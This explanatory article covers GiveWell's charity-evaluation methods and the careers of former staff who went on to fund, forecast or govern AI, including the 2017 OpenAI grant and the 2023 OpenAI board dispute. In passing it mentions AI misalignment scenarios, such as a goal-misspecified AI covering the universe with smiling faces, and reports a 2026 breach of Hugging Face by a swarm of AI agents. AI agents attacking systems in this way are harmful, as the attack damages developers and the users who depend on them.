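# GiveWell as a training ground for AI safety and governance figures

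## How did GiveWell work, and how did a charity evaluator come to study AI?

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities and advises donors on where their money is likely to do the most good. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, founded it in 2007. In 2011 they began a side project, GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities beyond proven global health charities. The project was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent of GiveWell in 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is now one of the largest funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several people who started at GiveWell or advised it have gone on to fund, forecast, build or govern AI.

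GiveWell still works mainly on global health and poverty. Its top charities distribute malaria nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay small incentives for infant vaccination. This work has little to do with AI. GiveWell's connection to AI comes partly from how it did its research and partly from one founder's slow change of mind.

### What GiveWell did for donors

According to GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2025), the organisation looks for charities where an additional donation will save or improve the most lives, rather than trying to rate every charity. It publishes its analysis so that donors can judge for themselves. This research is useful because donors can't tell from charities' appeals which programme does more good per dollar. GiveWell's *How we work 1 cost effectiveness* (2023) compares a programme that needs $50,000 to save a life with one that needs $5,000, where the same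 donation would save ten times as many lives.

To find cost-effective programmes, GiveWell reviews many quickly and then studies those that still look promising at greater length (GiveWell, 2026). It directed more than $400 million in 2025 and expected to direct close to $1 billion in 2026, according to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*. Some of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a GiveWell offshoot that has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations this year.

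### Showing the reasoning

From July 2009 to November 2010, GiveWell rated charities from zero to three stars because its followers wanted a conclusion they could use quickly. It dropped the stars after deciding that they misled people about its views, and went back to longer verdicts with the full review attached. GiveWell has preferred messy written arguments to simple scores in most of its work since, including its use of numbers.

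GiveWell's main numerical tool is the cost-effectiveness analysis, an estimate of how much good a given sum does, built from stated inputs that others can change. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), for example, describes a May 2026 grant of $276 million to buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell counts only about 46 million of these nets as additional, because without the grant the Global Fund, the largest funder of malaria work, would have spent about $115 million on both buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Global Fund can spend that money on delivery alone. Each additional net therefore costs $276 million divided by 46 million, or about $6.

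The next step is to estimate how many deaths the nets prevent. Among young children in these areas who have no nets, about 8.8 in every thousand die of malaria each year. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. Protecting a thousand children for a year therefore prevents roughly two to five deaths. However, many of the people under the nets are not small children, and nets in the DRC stay in good condition for only about 18 months. GiveWell's model gives a total of 67,000 deaths averted, or one for every 690 or so additional nets, at a cost of about $4,100 per death averted.

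To compare programs such as mosquito nets and vaccines, GiveWell expresses the value of each as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to very poor people, counting only what the cash adds to their consumption. This takes moral judgements as well as data. In the version of the model behind GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 and averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts as 116. Anyone who disagrees with 116 can substitute another number. The same document gives a wide range for each main input. For Uganda, uncertainty about the malaria death rate alone meant the result could be anywhere from 8 to 21 times the value of cash.

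GiveWell's best guess for its 2026 grant, its largest ever, is 16 times the benchmark, and it requires at least 6 times to fund anything. The middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8, which implies a slightly more than one-in-four chance that the grant falls below that minimum. GiveWell (2026) calls these analyses the most important input into its recommendations, but also "extremely rough". It says that nobody should take the figures literally, and that it uses them to identify large differences between programmes and to make staff think through things they might otherwise have skipped.

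### Checks and mistakes

Colleagues checked drafts before publication, and the charities discussed in them had a chance to correct factual errors. GiveWell sometimes published these checks too. One blog post described the debate over the bed-net estimate, after which GiveWell kept the Against Malaria Foundation in first place and listed benefits that the estimate still left out. For the 2026 grant, GiveWell also paid an independent researcher to replicate its analysis of survey data.

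These checks did not catch everything. On its public page of mistakes, GiveWell (2024) admits that spreadsheet errors in 2018 sent extra money to one top charity, and that in late 2014 it lacked confidence in the analyses behind its recommendations. Each major entry explains what went wrong and what GiveWell did about it. The most embarrassing mistake was in December 2007, when Karnofsky and Hassenfeld promoted GiveWell in blog comments without disclosing their connection to it, and in some cases deliberately hid who they were. The board fined each of them $5,000 and demoted Karnofsky.

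In a less dramatic entry that reveals more about its research, GiveWell faults its early blog for sounding more certain than GiveWell was. A 2009 post about celebrated charities it did not recommend implied that they were doing bad work, when GiveWell did not have the information to know. It is unusual for a charity, or anyone else, to treat a wrong level of confidence as an error even when every sentence was literally true.

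### How an interview became a public document

GiveWell could learn much of what it wanted to know only by talking to people, and from 2009 it regularly published notes from those conversations. A staff member interviewed an expert and summarised the main points, which the expert could then edit. GiveWell published only the version that the expert approved, and kept the whole conversation confidential on request. An audit in November 2012 found two cases in which GiveWell had mistakenly published unapproved drafts. GiveWell apologised, put private and public versions in separate folders and began weekly checks. The practice continued in full until October 2023, when GiveWell announced in *Notes from Research Conversations* (2023) that it would publish full notes less often.

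Interviewees who approve a summary before publication can remove anything indiscreet, and their approval confirms only that the summary is faithful, not that the expert is right. Still, readers get a statement that the expert is willing to stand behind. Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at Open Philanthropy, copied the method for his own calls on global catastrophes, space colonisation and the Industrial Revolution. He credited GiveWell's example, added a line on why he had chosen each person, and wrote that he would like others to do the same.

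GiveWell's *December 2, 2012 meeting about meta-research* (2012) summarises a discussion between Karnofsky and eight others, nearly all of them current or recent scientists. Among them were Dario Amodei, then at Stanford's medical school and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two people who became leading AI safety researchers: Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science student. The group discussed why science funding goes astray. Professors who sell projects well get the money, changing fields sets young researchers back badly, and labs have graduate students do by hand what cheap software could do. The notes contain nothing on whether AI might be dangerous. Machine learning came up as another field with bad habits, because researchers could see the test data for many benchmarks and so tuned their models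 to it, knowingly or not.

Fourteen months later, GiveWell devoted a whole interview to that subject. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, being interviewed by Steinhardt and Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell who later headed Open Philanthropy. Russell described a field that had hardly begun. A few years earlier, a panel on risks convened by the main professional association for AI had concluded that the technology was too distant to worry about. The US Air Force had a testing programme for autonomous systems, but its focus was narrow. The new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was trying to turn abstract speculation into technical work and had not got far.

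Russell thought researchers neglected the topic for reasons that had little to do with its merits. Some associated it with science fiction, some saw it as an attack on their field, and others were busy with more immediate problems. The deeper obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. It was unclear how to specify a goal for a machine that would not lead to unacceptable decisions, and training the machine by reward did not solve this, because somebody still had to define what earned the reward. Russell suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers. They would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some results, and government science funders were unlikely to pay before that. This was useful for a philanthropist to know, because it identified work that governments would probably not fund for years.

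### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard the argument for AI risk in 2007, GiveWell's first year, according to *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the history of his views that he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016. That year he met people who would later belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. They introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), whose central worry was that a very powerful AI system might not share human values. Karnofsky found this fascinating and accepted the basic logic, but he did nothing about it, mainly because hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed it. He took their silence to mean that good counterarguments existed somewhere.

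GiveWell had grown out of this outlook. He thought that any one person's reasoning was very unreliable, and that good ideas come from feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. Charities had poor feedback loops, which he hoped measurement and openness would improve, but MIRI's project had almost none.

In 2011, with GiveWell Labs in preparation and more donors asking him about MIRI, he examined the organisation more closely, and in 2012 he published a long critique. He criticised MIRI for its few impressive achievements and endorsements, and for what he saw as its resistance to measurable tests of its views. He also rejected the argument, common among MIRI's supporters though not at MIRI itself, that the goal was so important that it justified a donation however small the chance of success. His technical objection was that MIRI assumed future AI would be an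 "agent", a system that acts on its own to achieve goals, when it might just as well be a "tool" that works out answers and leaves people to act on them. He guessed that this distinction was the missing counterargument, which the experts had in mind but had not bothered to write down.

The argument continued in person on 27 October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript with a summary that all five had approved. Karnofsky thought many of the hardest safety problems would be best solved later, with help from more advanced tool-like AI. Yudkowsky answered that progress might be too fast to leave time for that. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to inspect the internal state of a question-answering AI, but Yudkowsky expected the inner workings of such programs to be opaque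 at first. He also gave the example of an AI that is built to produce smiling faces and covers the universe with them instead of making people happy. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible.

By his own account, Karnofsky was persuaded mostly by evidence about the experts. After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss MIRI's questions, but were uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 GiveWell began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, and the Russell interview the next month supported their account. By June Karnofsky was writing that the lack of activity probably did not reflect "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

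Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it was published. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received considerable praise, Russell and others agreed that the alignment problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher reply with the tool argument. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. Developments in AI had also weakened his technical objection. With deep learning and reinforcement learning, agents might well be easier to build than tools, and the systems were very hard to interpret, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

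Karnofsky's faith in feedback loops had also weakened. One of GiveWell Labs' first projects was a study of the history of philanthropy, starting with a hundred claimed successes, and many of the impressive ones had involved less trial and error than he expected. That made it easier to take a long-term, hard-to-measure cause seriously. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of AI safety research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, and in 2016 Karnofsky argued publicly that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

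This account relies on Karnofsky's recollection of his own reasoning, though the June 2014 statement and the Russell notes date from the time and support the middle of the story. He resolved to read less into the silence of experts and to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. That lesson is more open to dispute than the account itself, because effective altruists had done much to bring him the argument about AI, and by 2016 they were his colleagues and, in Beckstead's case, his housemate. Karnofsky himself raised the influence of his social circle and judged it a relatively minor factor.

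## Who moved from GiveWell into AI, and what did they do there?

At least six former GiveWell employees now work in AI or fund work on it. Alexander Berger is chief executive of Coefficient Giving. Helen Toner is executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the company's chief executive. Ajeya Cotra assesses risks at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Josh Rosenberg heads the Forecasting Research Institute. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and Neil Buddy Shah chairs the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

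The phrase "began at GiveWell" is a little loose for these people. Open Philanthropy's staff were part of GiveWell until 2017, so anyone hired for it before then can fairly name either organization. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that she graduated in 2016 and "went to GiveWell". Her Open Philanthropy biography describes the same job as joining Open Philanthropy in July 2016. The phrase is loose for Shah for a different reason, since he already had a career when he came to GiveWell in 2020.

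Dario Amodei doesn't belong on the list, although he took part in GiveWell's 2012 meeting on science funding and in the 2013 debate with Yudkowsky. He was a scientific advisor with his own research career, and GiveWell did not train him.

### Berger, Rosenberg and Cotra

Berger is the clearest example of someone who started at GiveWell. As a student at Stanford, he read a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and took time off to live in India, where he discovered GiveWell. He contacted Elie Hassenfeld, volunteered for a summer and became the fifth employee in July 2011, according to EA Forum's *Alexander Berger*. Coefficient Giving's *Alexander Berger* describes his first job as evidence reviews and cost-effectiveness analyses in global health. He co-founded GiveWell Labs in 2011. He later led Open Philanthropy's first process for choosing causes, trained its programme officers, and in 2017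 became the independent organisation's first employee. He ran its global health work as co-chief executive and has been sole chief executive since 2023.

Berger did not join the organisation because of AI, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that he was "a bit skeptical" of its interest in newer causes such as AI risk. He knew the subject, having helped interview Stuart Russell about it in February 2014. Berger now thinks that the early bets on AI "have aged really well", though he is judging his own organisation's record. Smith's example is Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. This is good evidence that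 Redwood has expertise that a leading company wants, but weaker evidence that the funding has made AI safer.

Berger's explanation for the AI work draws more on philosophy than on his work as a GiveWell analyst. He told Smith that AI had looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and that this justified the attention. GiveWell's charity work also involved multiplying chances by benefits, but in *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2015* (2015), Berger wrote that he was much more sceptical than some colleagues about how much the cost-effectiveness models could teach them, particularly on deworming. He trusted the case for malaria nets because they would still be remarkably good value even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of several. By then he was spending nearly all his working hours on US policy for Open Philanthropy.

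Rosenberg stayed in charity research much longer, spending nearly a decade at GiveWell before moving to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and surveys experts about AI and other subjects. In the 2015 post, he described giving 85% of his donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell's top recommendation, and 10% to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. He thought GiveWell's models undervalued GiveDirectly because they left out its possible influence on governments and other donors. He set aside the last 5% for charities GiveWell did not recommend, because he spent so much time "thinking within the GiveWell framework" and might be missing something.

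Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, where she founded the effective altruism student group and taught a course on the subject. In her early projects at Open Philanthropy, she examined whether cage-free housing is better for hens, what an extra home in a city like San Francisco is worth to society, and how a funder should divide its budget between different moral outlooks. She turned to AI in 2018. Her best-known work is the biological anchors forecast of 2020, and she led the organisation's grantmaking for technical AI safety from late 2023.

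In September 2024, Ajeya Cotra was worn out and took four months off. She considered becoming an independent writer, but came back to advise Emily Oehlsen, the new head of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks. She then left for METR, where she works on how people might lose control of advanced AI and how large that risk is, according to METR's page *Ajeya Cotra*. She told 80,000 Hours that a narrower organisation would let her go deeper, which was also much of what had drawn her to GiveWell.

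### Toner and the OpenAI board

Toner's work at GiveWell is harder to establish. She graduated in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne in 2014. The main first-hand evidence is one paragraph in the 2015 donations post, which lists staff by start date after the two founders and puts her twelfth. She was still building up her savings, so she made only very modest donations, which went to the Against Malaria Foundation. She wrote that she had enjoyed the "intense debate and discussion" over that year's cost-effectiveness analyses and recommendations. This shows that she was on the staff by December 2015 and took part in its debates about charities, but the paragraph doesn't give her job title, starting date or projects.

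Toner's AI work began soon afterwards, in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, according to her podcast interview in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025). She "happened to be working there" when the organisation wanted to do much more on AI, and she became roughly its main person on policy and governance. Her CSET biography also mentions Open Philanthropy but not GiveWell. Some accounts say that she researched military AI at GiveWell, probably referring to this period, when the two organisations shared staff. In 2017 she recommended a $1.5 million grant to the UCLA School of Law for work on AI governance, and a smaller one to support a manuscript on technological risks by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy.

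Toner spent nine months in Beijing studying China's AI industry, then helped found CSET in January 2019. Open Philanthropy paid for much of it with a $55 million grant, its largest to date, according to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. The founders expected Washington to need better analysis of AI and national security than it was getting. That June, Toner testified before a congressional commission on China. She told its members that AI was a very general set of techniques that researchers mostly shared openly, and that treating it as a device to lock inside US borders would lead to mistakes. To test a claim about AI, she liked to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" and see whether it still made sense. In 2020 she and Jacob Steinhardt, who had interviewed Russell with Berger, published advice on when machine learning is too unreliable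 for high-stakes uses.

In 2021 Karnofsky invited Toner to take his seat on the OpenAI board, which he had held since Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, the two sides agreed that Altman would come back and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board.

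Toner gave more detail in May 2024, accusing Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events inside the company and in some cases lying outright. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that it did not know Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he more than once gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner and Altman had also clashed over a CSET paper from October 2023. The paper, on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise, was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Altman complained to her that it could cause trouble while a federal regulator was investigating OpenAI.

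Toner told Clearer Thinking that the widespread view of Altman's dismissal as a fight between safety and progress, which had taken hold within hours, was "just not at all connected to reality". Her complaints, including those involving safety, are all about whether directors could rely on what the chief executive told them. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, partly supports her. It found a breakdown of trust and no sign that the board had acted over product safety or the pace of development, but it also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

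On the podcast, Toner drew two lessons from what had happened. The first was that many people had bad things to say about a powerful person, but each had good reason to keep quiet while that person seemed likely to stay in power. The second was that a corporate structure designed to put the public interest first had turned out to be far from enough under pressure. In November 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that she still got "really wide-ranging reactions" to the decision.

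None of these explanations mentions GiveWell. A former charity analyst might well care whether an organisation's leaders describe it accurately, but so might any director, and Toner had spent most of the intervening eight years on policy. GiveWell built its reputation by publishing its reasons at length, but the board gave one vague reason and then said almost nothing while others gave their accounts. Toner accepts that this frustrated many people, and says the reasons for it are complicated and "really not that interesting".

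### Karnofsky and Shah at Anthropic

Karnofsky stepped away from leading Open Philanthropy's AI work in 2023. The next year, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he wrote about "if-then commitments," in which a developer promises that if its model proves capable of something dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, it will have certain protections in place or delay the model. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and a co-founder.

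At Anthropic, Karnofsky has worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main rules for managing severe risks. The first version, from September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments that defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. It committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Under the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. This version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, and it requires the company to publish safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its models. Karnofsky defended the change publicly. The argument for it is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer. Critics could reply that a commitment is most useful when it has become hard to keep.

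The risk reports most resemble GiveWell's work, since they set out a long argument in public for outsiders to criticize. The if-then format also recalls Karnofsky's 2012 critique of MIRI, in which he faulted the organization for resisting measurable tests of its views. But he co-founded GiveWell, so any resemblance is at least as likely to show his influence on GiveWell as GiveWell's influence on him.

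Shah's formal position at Anthropic gives him more authority over an AI company than any of the others has today. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names him as chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026. The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect a growing share of Anthropic's seven directors, and eventually a majority. It also advises the company's leaders on major decisions. The other trustees are Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat is vacant because its last holder took a job at Anthropic. According to Anthropic, trustees own no equity in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it.

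Shah trained as a physician and development economist. He was already running IDinsight, which advises on data and evidence in global development, when GiveWell's *Introducing our new Managing Director* (2020) announced his appointment. Devex reports that he joined GiveWell in July 2020 and stayed just under two years before becoming head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a job he still holds. GiveWell hired him to help set its strategy and expand its research, so it was relying on experience he already had.

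The trust may soon face the kind of pressure that defeated the OpenAI board. Kahn reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation above $2 trillion, and reportedly plans to give its founders extra voting power. Toner warned in 2025 that structures "supposed to work in theory" might face this test more than once.

### Did GiveWell form these people or attract them?

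The simplest explanation for these careers is that GiveWell attracted people who were already strongly altruistic. Cotra says that she "fell headfirst into the EA rabbit hole" at 13, about nine years before GiveWell hired her. Toner had led an effective altruism student group in Melbourne. Berger donated a kidney to a stranger in the year he joined. For much of that period, GiveWell was one of the few workplaces that suited people like this.

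Cotra's account supports this. She chose GiveWell because it had looked most deeply into which charities were best, and because Karnofsky worked there. She admired its public page of mistakes and its refusal to run donation-matching campaigns, which it thought misleading because the big donor would usually have given the money anyway. GiveWell's habits had thus influenced her before she worked there, by attracting her to the organisation. She says that if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have joined a training programme for AI safety researchers and then a safety group.

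But selecting for effective altruism is different from selecting for an interest in AI. Berger was doubtful about AI, Cotra first worked on hens and housing, and Toner describes her move as partly luck. All three worked at an organisation whose leader was coming to believe that AI was extremely important, and which had the money to act on that belief when few others did. This can explain how Toner got into AI policy, regardless of what GiveWell taught her.

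There is also some evidence that GiveWell trained its staff. In 2015 it encouraged all of them to put their own values into its cost-effectiveness model and then argue about the differences. Hassenfeld had distrusted such estimates, but he gave them more weight in his own donations after the staff largely agreed that cash did much less good per dollar than nets or deworming. Karnofsky's own analysis favoured deworming over nets, but he deferred to the group, which rated them about equal, because he'd had every chance to persuade his colleagues and had not done so. A recent graduate like Toner had an unusual chance to see both founders give way to an argument. But the exercise alone doesn't explain why anyone moved into AI, since all staff could take part and GiveWell's main work stayed in global health.

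Cotra gives the most direct account of learning on the job, and she mostly credits Karnofsky, her manager. He argued with her about the content of her research and wanted answers to the ten best counterarguments, and then to the replies. She thinks that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do this work. But she traces her desire to get to the bottom of a question to childhood, when she loved mathematics for the same reason, so Karnofsky seems mainly to have given her the questions and the time to pursue them.

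Cotra sees some of GiveWell's method in the best AI safety organisations. GiveWell puts numbers on moral judgements that surveys and odd studies can't settle, and expects people to argue with the numbers. She finds Redwood Research willing to do the same, but considers this typical of effective altruist organisations in general, so people could have learned it without working at GiveWell.

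## Which of GiveWell's habits survived in AI grantmaking?

GiveWell can estimate what it costs to avert a death with malaria nets because researchers have counted malaria deaths and run trials of nets, but nobody can run a trial of averting an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy therefore kept GiveWell's aim of doing as much good as possible with each dollar but gave up much of its method. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said the two organisations had in some ways "opposite philosophies". GiveWell wanted proven programmes whose whole case it could publish, while Open Philanthropy wanted bold ones that might take long discussion and much trust to understand.

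### Choosing causes

Open Philanthropy chose causes before it chose grants. It spent about two years comparing causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much extra money would help). Hiring also affected which causes it chose, because Karnofsky thought results depended heavily on having the right person in charge.

He thought AI was very important and very neglected, though he was "a little bit less sure of the tractability". In 2018 he saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He didn't trust detailed plans for a technology that didn't exist yet, so he mostly wanted his grants to build a field. If powerful AI did arrive, hundreds or thousands of people would already have spent their careers on what could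 go wrong.

A funder who looks for neglected causes will usually find little evidence. As Karnofsky pointed out, good evidence tends to exist because somebody has already put a lot of money and effort into the question.

Open Philanthropy at first hoped to compare all its grants on one scale, as GiveWell compares bed nets with cash transfers. It would estimate the good each grant did per dollar and compare that with the good done by the last dollar it would otherwise spend. The plan ran into trouble because the estimates depended on how much a chicken counts relative to a person. Karnofsky supposed that $1,000 could help either one person or 1,000 chickens by the same amount. If a chicken counts for a tenth as much as a person, the chicken grant does 100 times as much good, but if chickens count for nothing, it does none. One philosophical guess could therefore move the whole budget. The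 same problem arises on a larger scale with people who might live in future centuries.

Open Philanthropy divided its money among broad worldviews and judged each grant by the standards of the worldview it belonged to. It asks how much a farming grant helps chickens and how much an AI grant reduces the risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky admitted that the division rested partly on intuition. The division means Open Philanthropy can justify an AI grant without proving that the money does more good than it would if spent on malaria nets.

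### Betting on hits

In April 2016, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. He was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail. His historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who paid for the early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that successes are more likely to be remembered than failures, but thought the pool of comparable donors had been fairly small.

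The reasoning depends on expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. In an example with invented numbers, a $10 million grant pays for AI safety research that, if it succeeds, prevents a disaster that would have killed 10 million people.

| Invented chance of success | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | $100 |
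| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

GiveWell estimated that its 2026 nets grant would cost about $4,100 per death averted. If the imaginary AI grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, it is about four times as good as the nets, and at 1 in 10,000 it is less than half as good. The nets estimate is uncertain too, but the middle half of GiveWell's range spans only a factor of about four. For the AI grant, it would be hard to say which row of the table is right, or whether the true figure is in the table at all. A donor can still use the calculation to see that the AI grant beats the nets only if its chance of success is better than about 1 in 4,100.

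Karnofsky thought that precise estimates of this kind were often impossible. He suggested considering the best and worst plausible outcomes, then relying on someone who knew the field extremely well. This changed who had to be convinced. Final approval lay with Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, who with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money. Under what they called the 50/40/10 rule, Karnofsky and Tuna had to be persuaded of the case for only half of a programme officer's grants, by dollar value. For another 40%, they only had to understand why the officer favoured the grant. The last 10% needed only a short email and went ahead after 24 hours unless they saw a serious problem.

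### The OpenAI grant

The best-documented example in AI is the grant of $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy announced to OpenAI in March 2017 (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky would join the board, oversee safety and governance with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected this involvement to do more good than the money.

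Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk. It also thought a leading laboratory could make safety research a respectable career. Karnofsky later added that most such laboratories belonged to companies with little use for a philanthropist's money, and that OpenAI was an exception. Initially, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. Open Philanthropy expected this difference to lead to useful arguments.

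The prediction about OpenAI's importance was right. It is much harder to tell whether the grant made OpenAI safer. One of Open Philanthropy's planned follow-up questions was whether the partnership led to concrete changes at OpenAI or in Open Philanthropy's own thinking. In 2018 Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that it would not be appropriate for a director to separate his contribution from the organisation's. He said he would be happy if OpenAI turned out to be a good influence, whether or not Open Philanthropy had caused it. Directors have reasons to be discreet, but Karnofsky was declining to answer the kind of question GiveWell answered about its largest grant, where it counted only half the nets because others would have paid for the rest. Karnofsky's board seat later passed to Helen Toner, who lost it after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

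Some critics thought the price was too high. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017) noted that $30 million was about 3% of what OpenAI would eventually have, but by his count more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He concluded that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, which might lead later donors to assume that it was a good place to put money for AI safety. A commenter replied that OpenAI's billion dollars had been pledged rather than paid, so the cash might have mattered. Hoffman answered that, if so, the grant was helping to expand an organisation whose mission he thought increased the danger from AI. Defenders of the grant have since said that OpenAI would have started without it and would probably have gone to investors sooner.

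Other critics objected to the personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its announcement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the laboratories that best fitted its plans. The critics argued that even honest people can't be relied on to judge impartially in such a position, and that a stricter rule might have led to a different decision.

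Karnofsky had answered this kind of objection in general terms in the 2016 essay. He agreed that friendships brought a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". But his interest in doing good had led him to befriend people who shared it, and they gave some of the advice he valued most. He thought that if a handful of grants would do most of the good, ignoring these people could mean missing one of those grants. His precautions were to tell decision-makers about any ties, look hard for opposing arguments, have staff learn the main issues for themselves, keep asking how relationships might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues without such ties.

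This is a good argument for listening to friends, but it is less convincing when the money is going to their employer, because they then have an interest in the answer. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy also talked to other laboratories and to safety organisations, and it published details of who lived with whom, which few funders would have done. Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

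### Cotra's search for better reasons

Ajeya Cotra stayed away from Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for years, partly because of how it chose them. She told 80,000 Hours that it made most grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 using rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She thought this was reasonable, but wanted to know which problem a line of research addressed, why it might work and what success would mean.

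The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 finally pushed Cotra into grantmaking. The exchange's charitable foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, who now might not get it or might have to give it back. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding and needed extra staff to handle the applications. Cotra had never led a grant before, and she made roughly 50 in about six weeks.

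Many of the grants Cotra handled were for research on interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside an AI system, or on making systems harder to fool. They seemed like sensible bets, but nobody had spelled out how the research would eventually help prevent AI from taking over. By then everyone who had worked on the technical safety portfolio had left, some for the FTX foundation. Cotra took over the portfolio in late 2023.

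She wanted the programme to have a developed inside view, meaning a judgement based on its own model of how the research would help rather than on track records or other people's opinions. If a critic said that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted to be able to say more than that it was wise to support a range of things. This made her approach closer to GiveWell's than that of the earlier AI grantmakers had been. GiveWell's models also set out each step between the donation and the result, although GiveWell has data for many of the steps.

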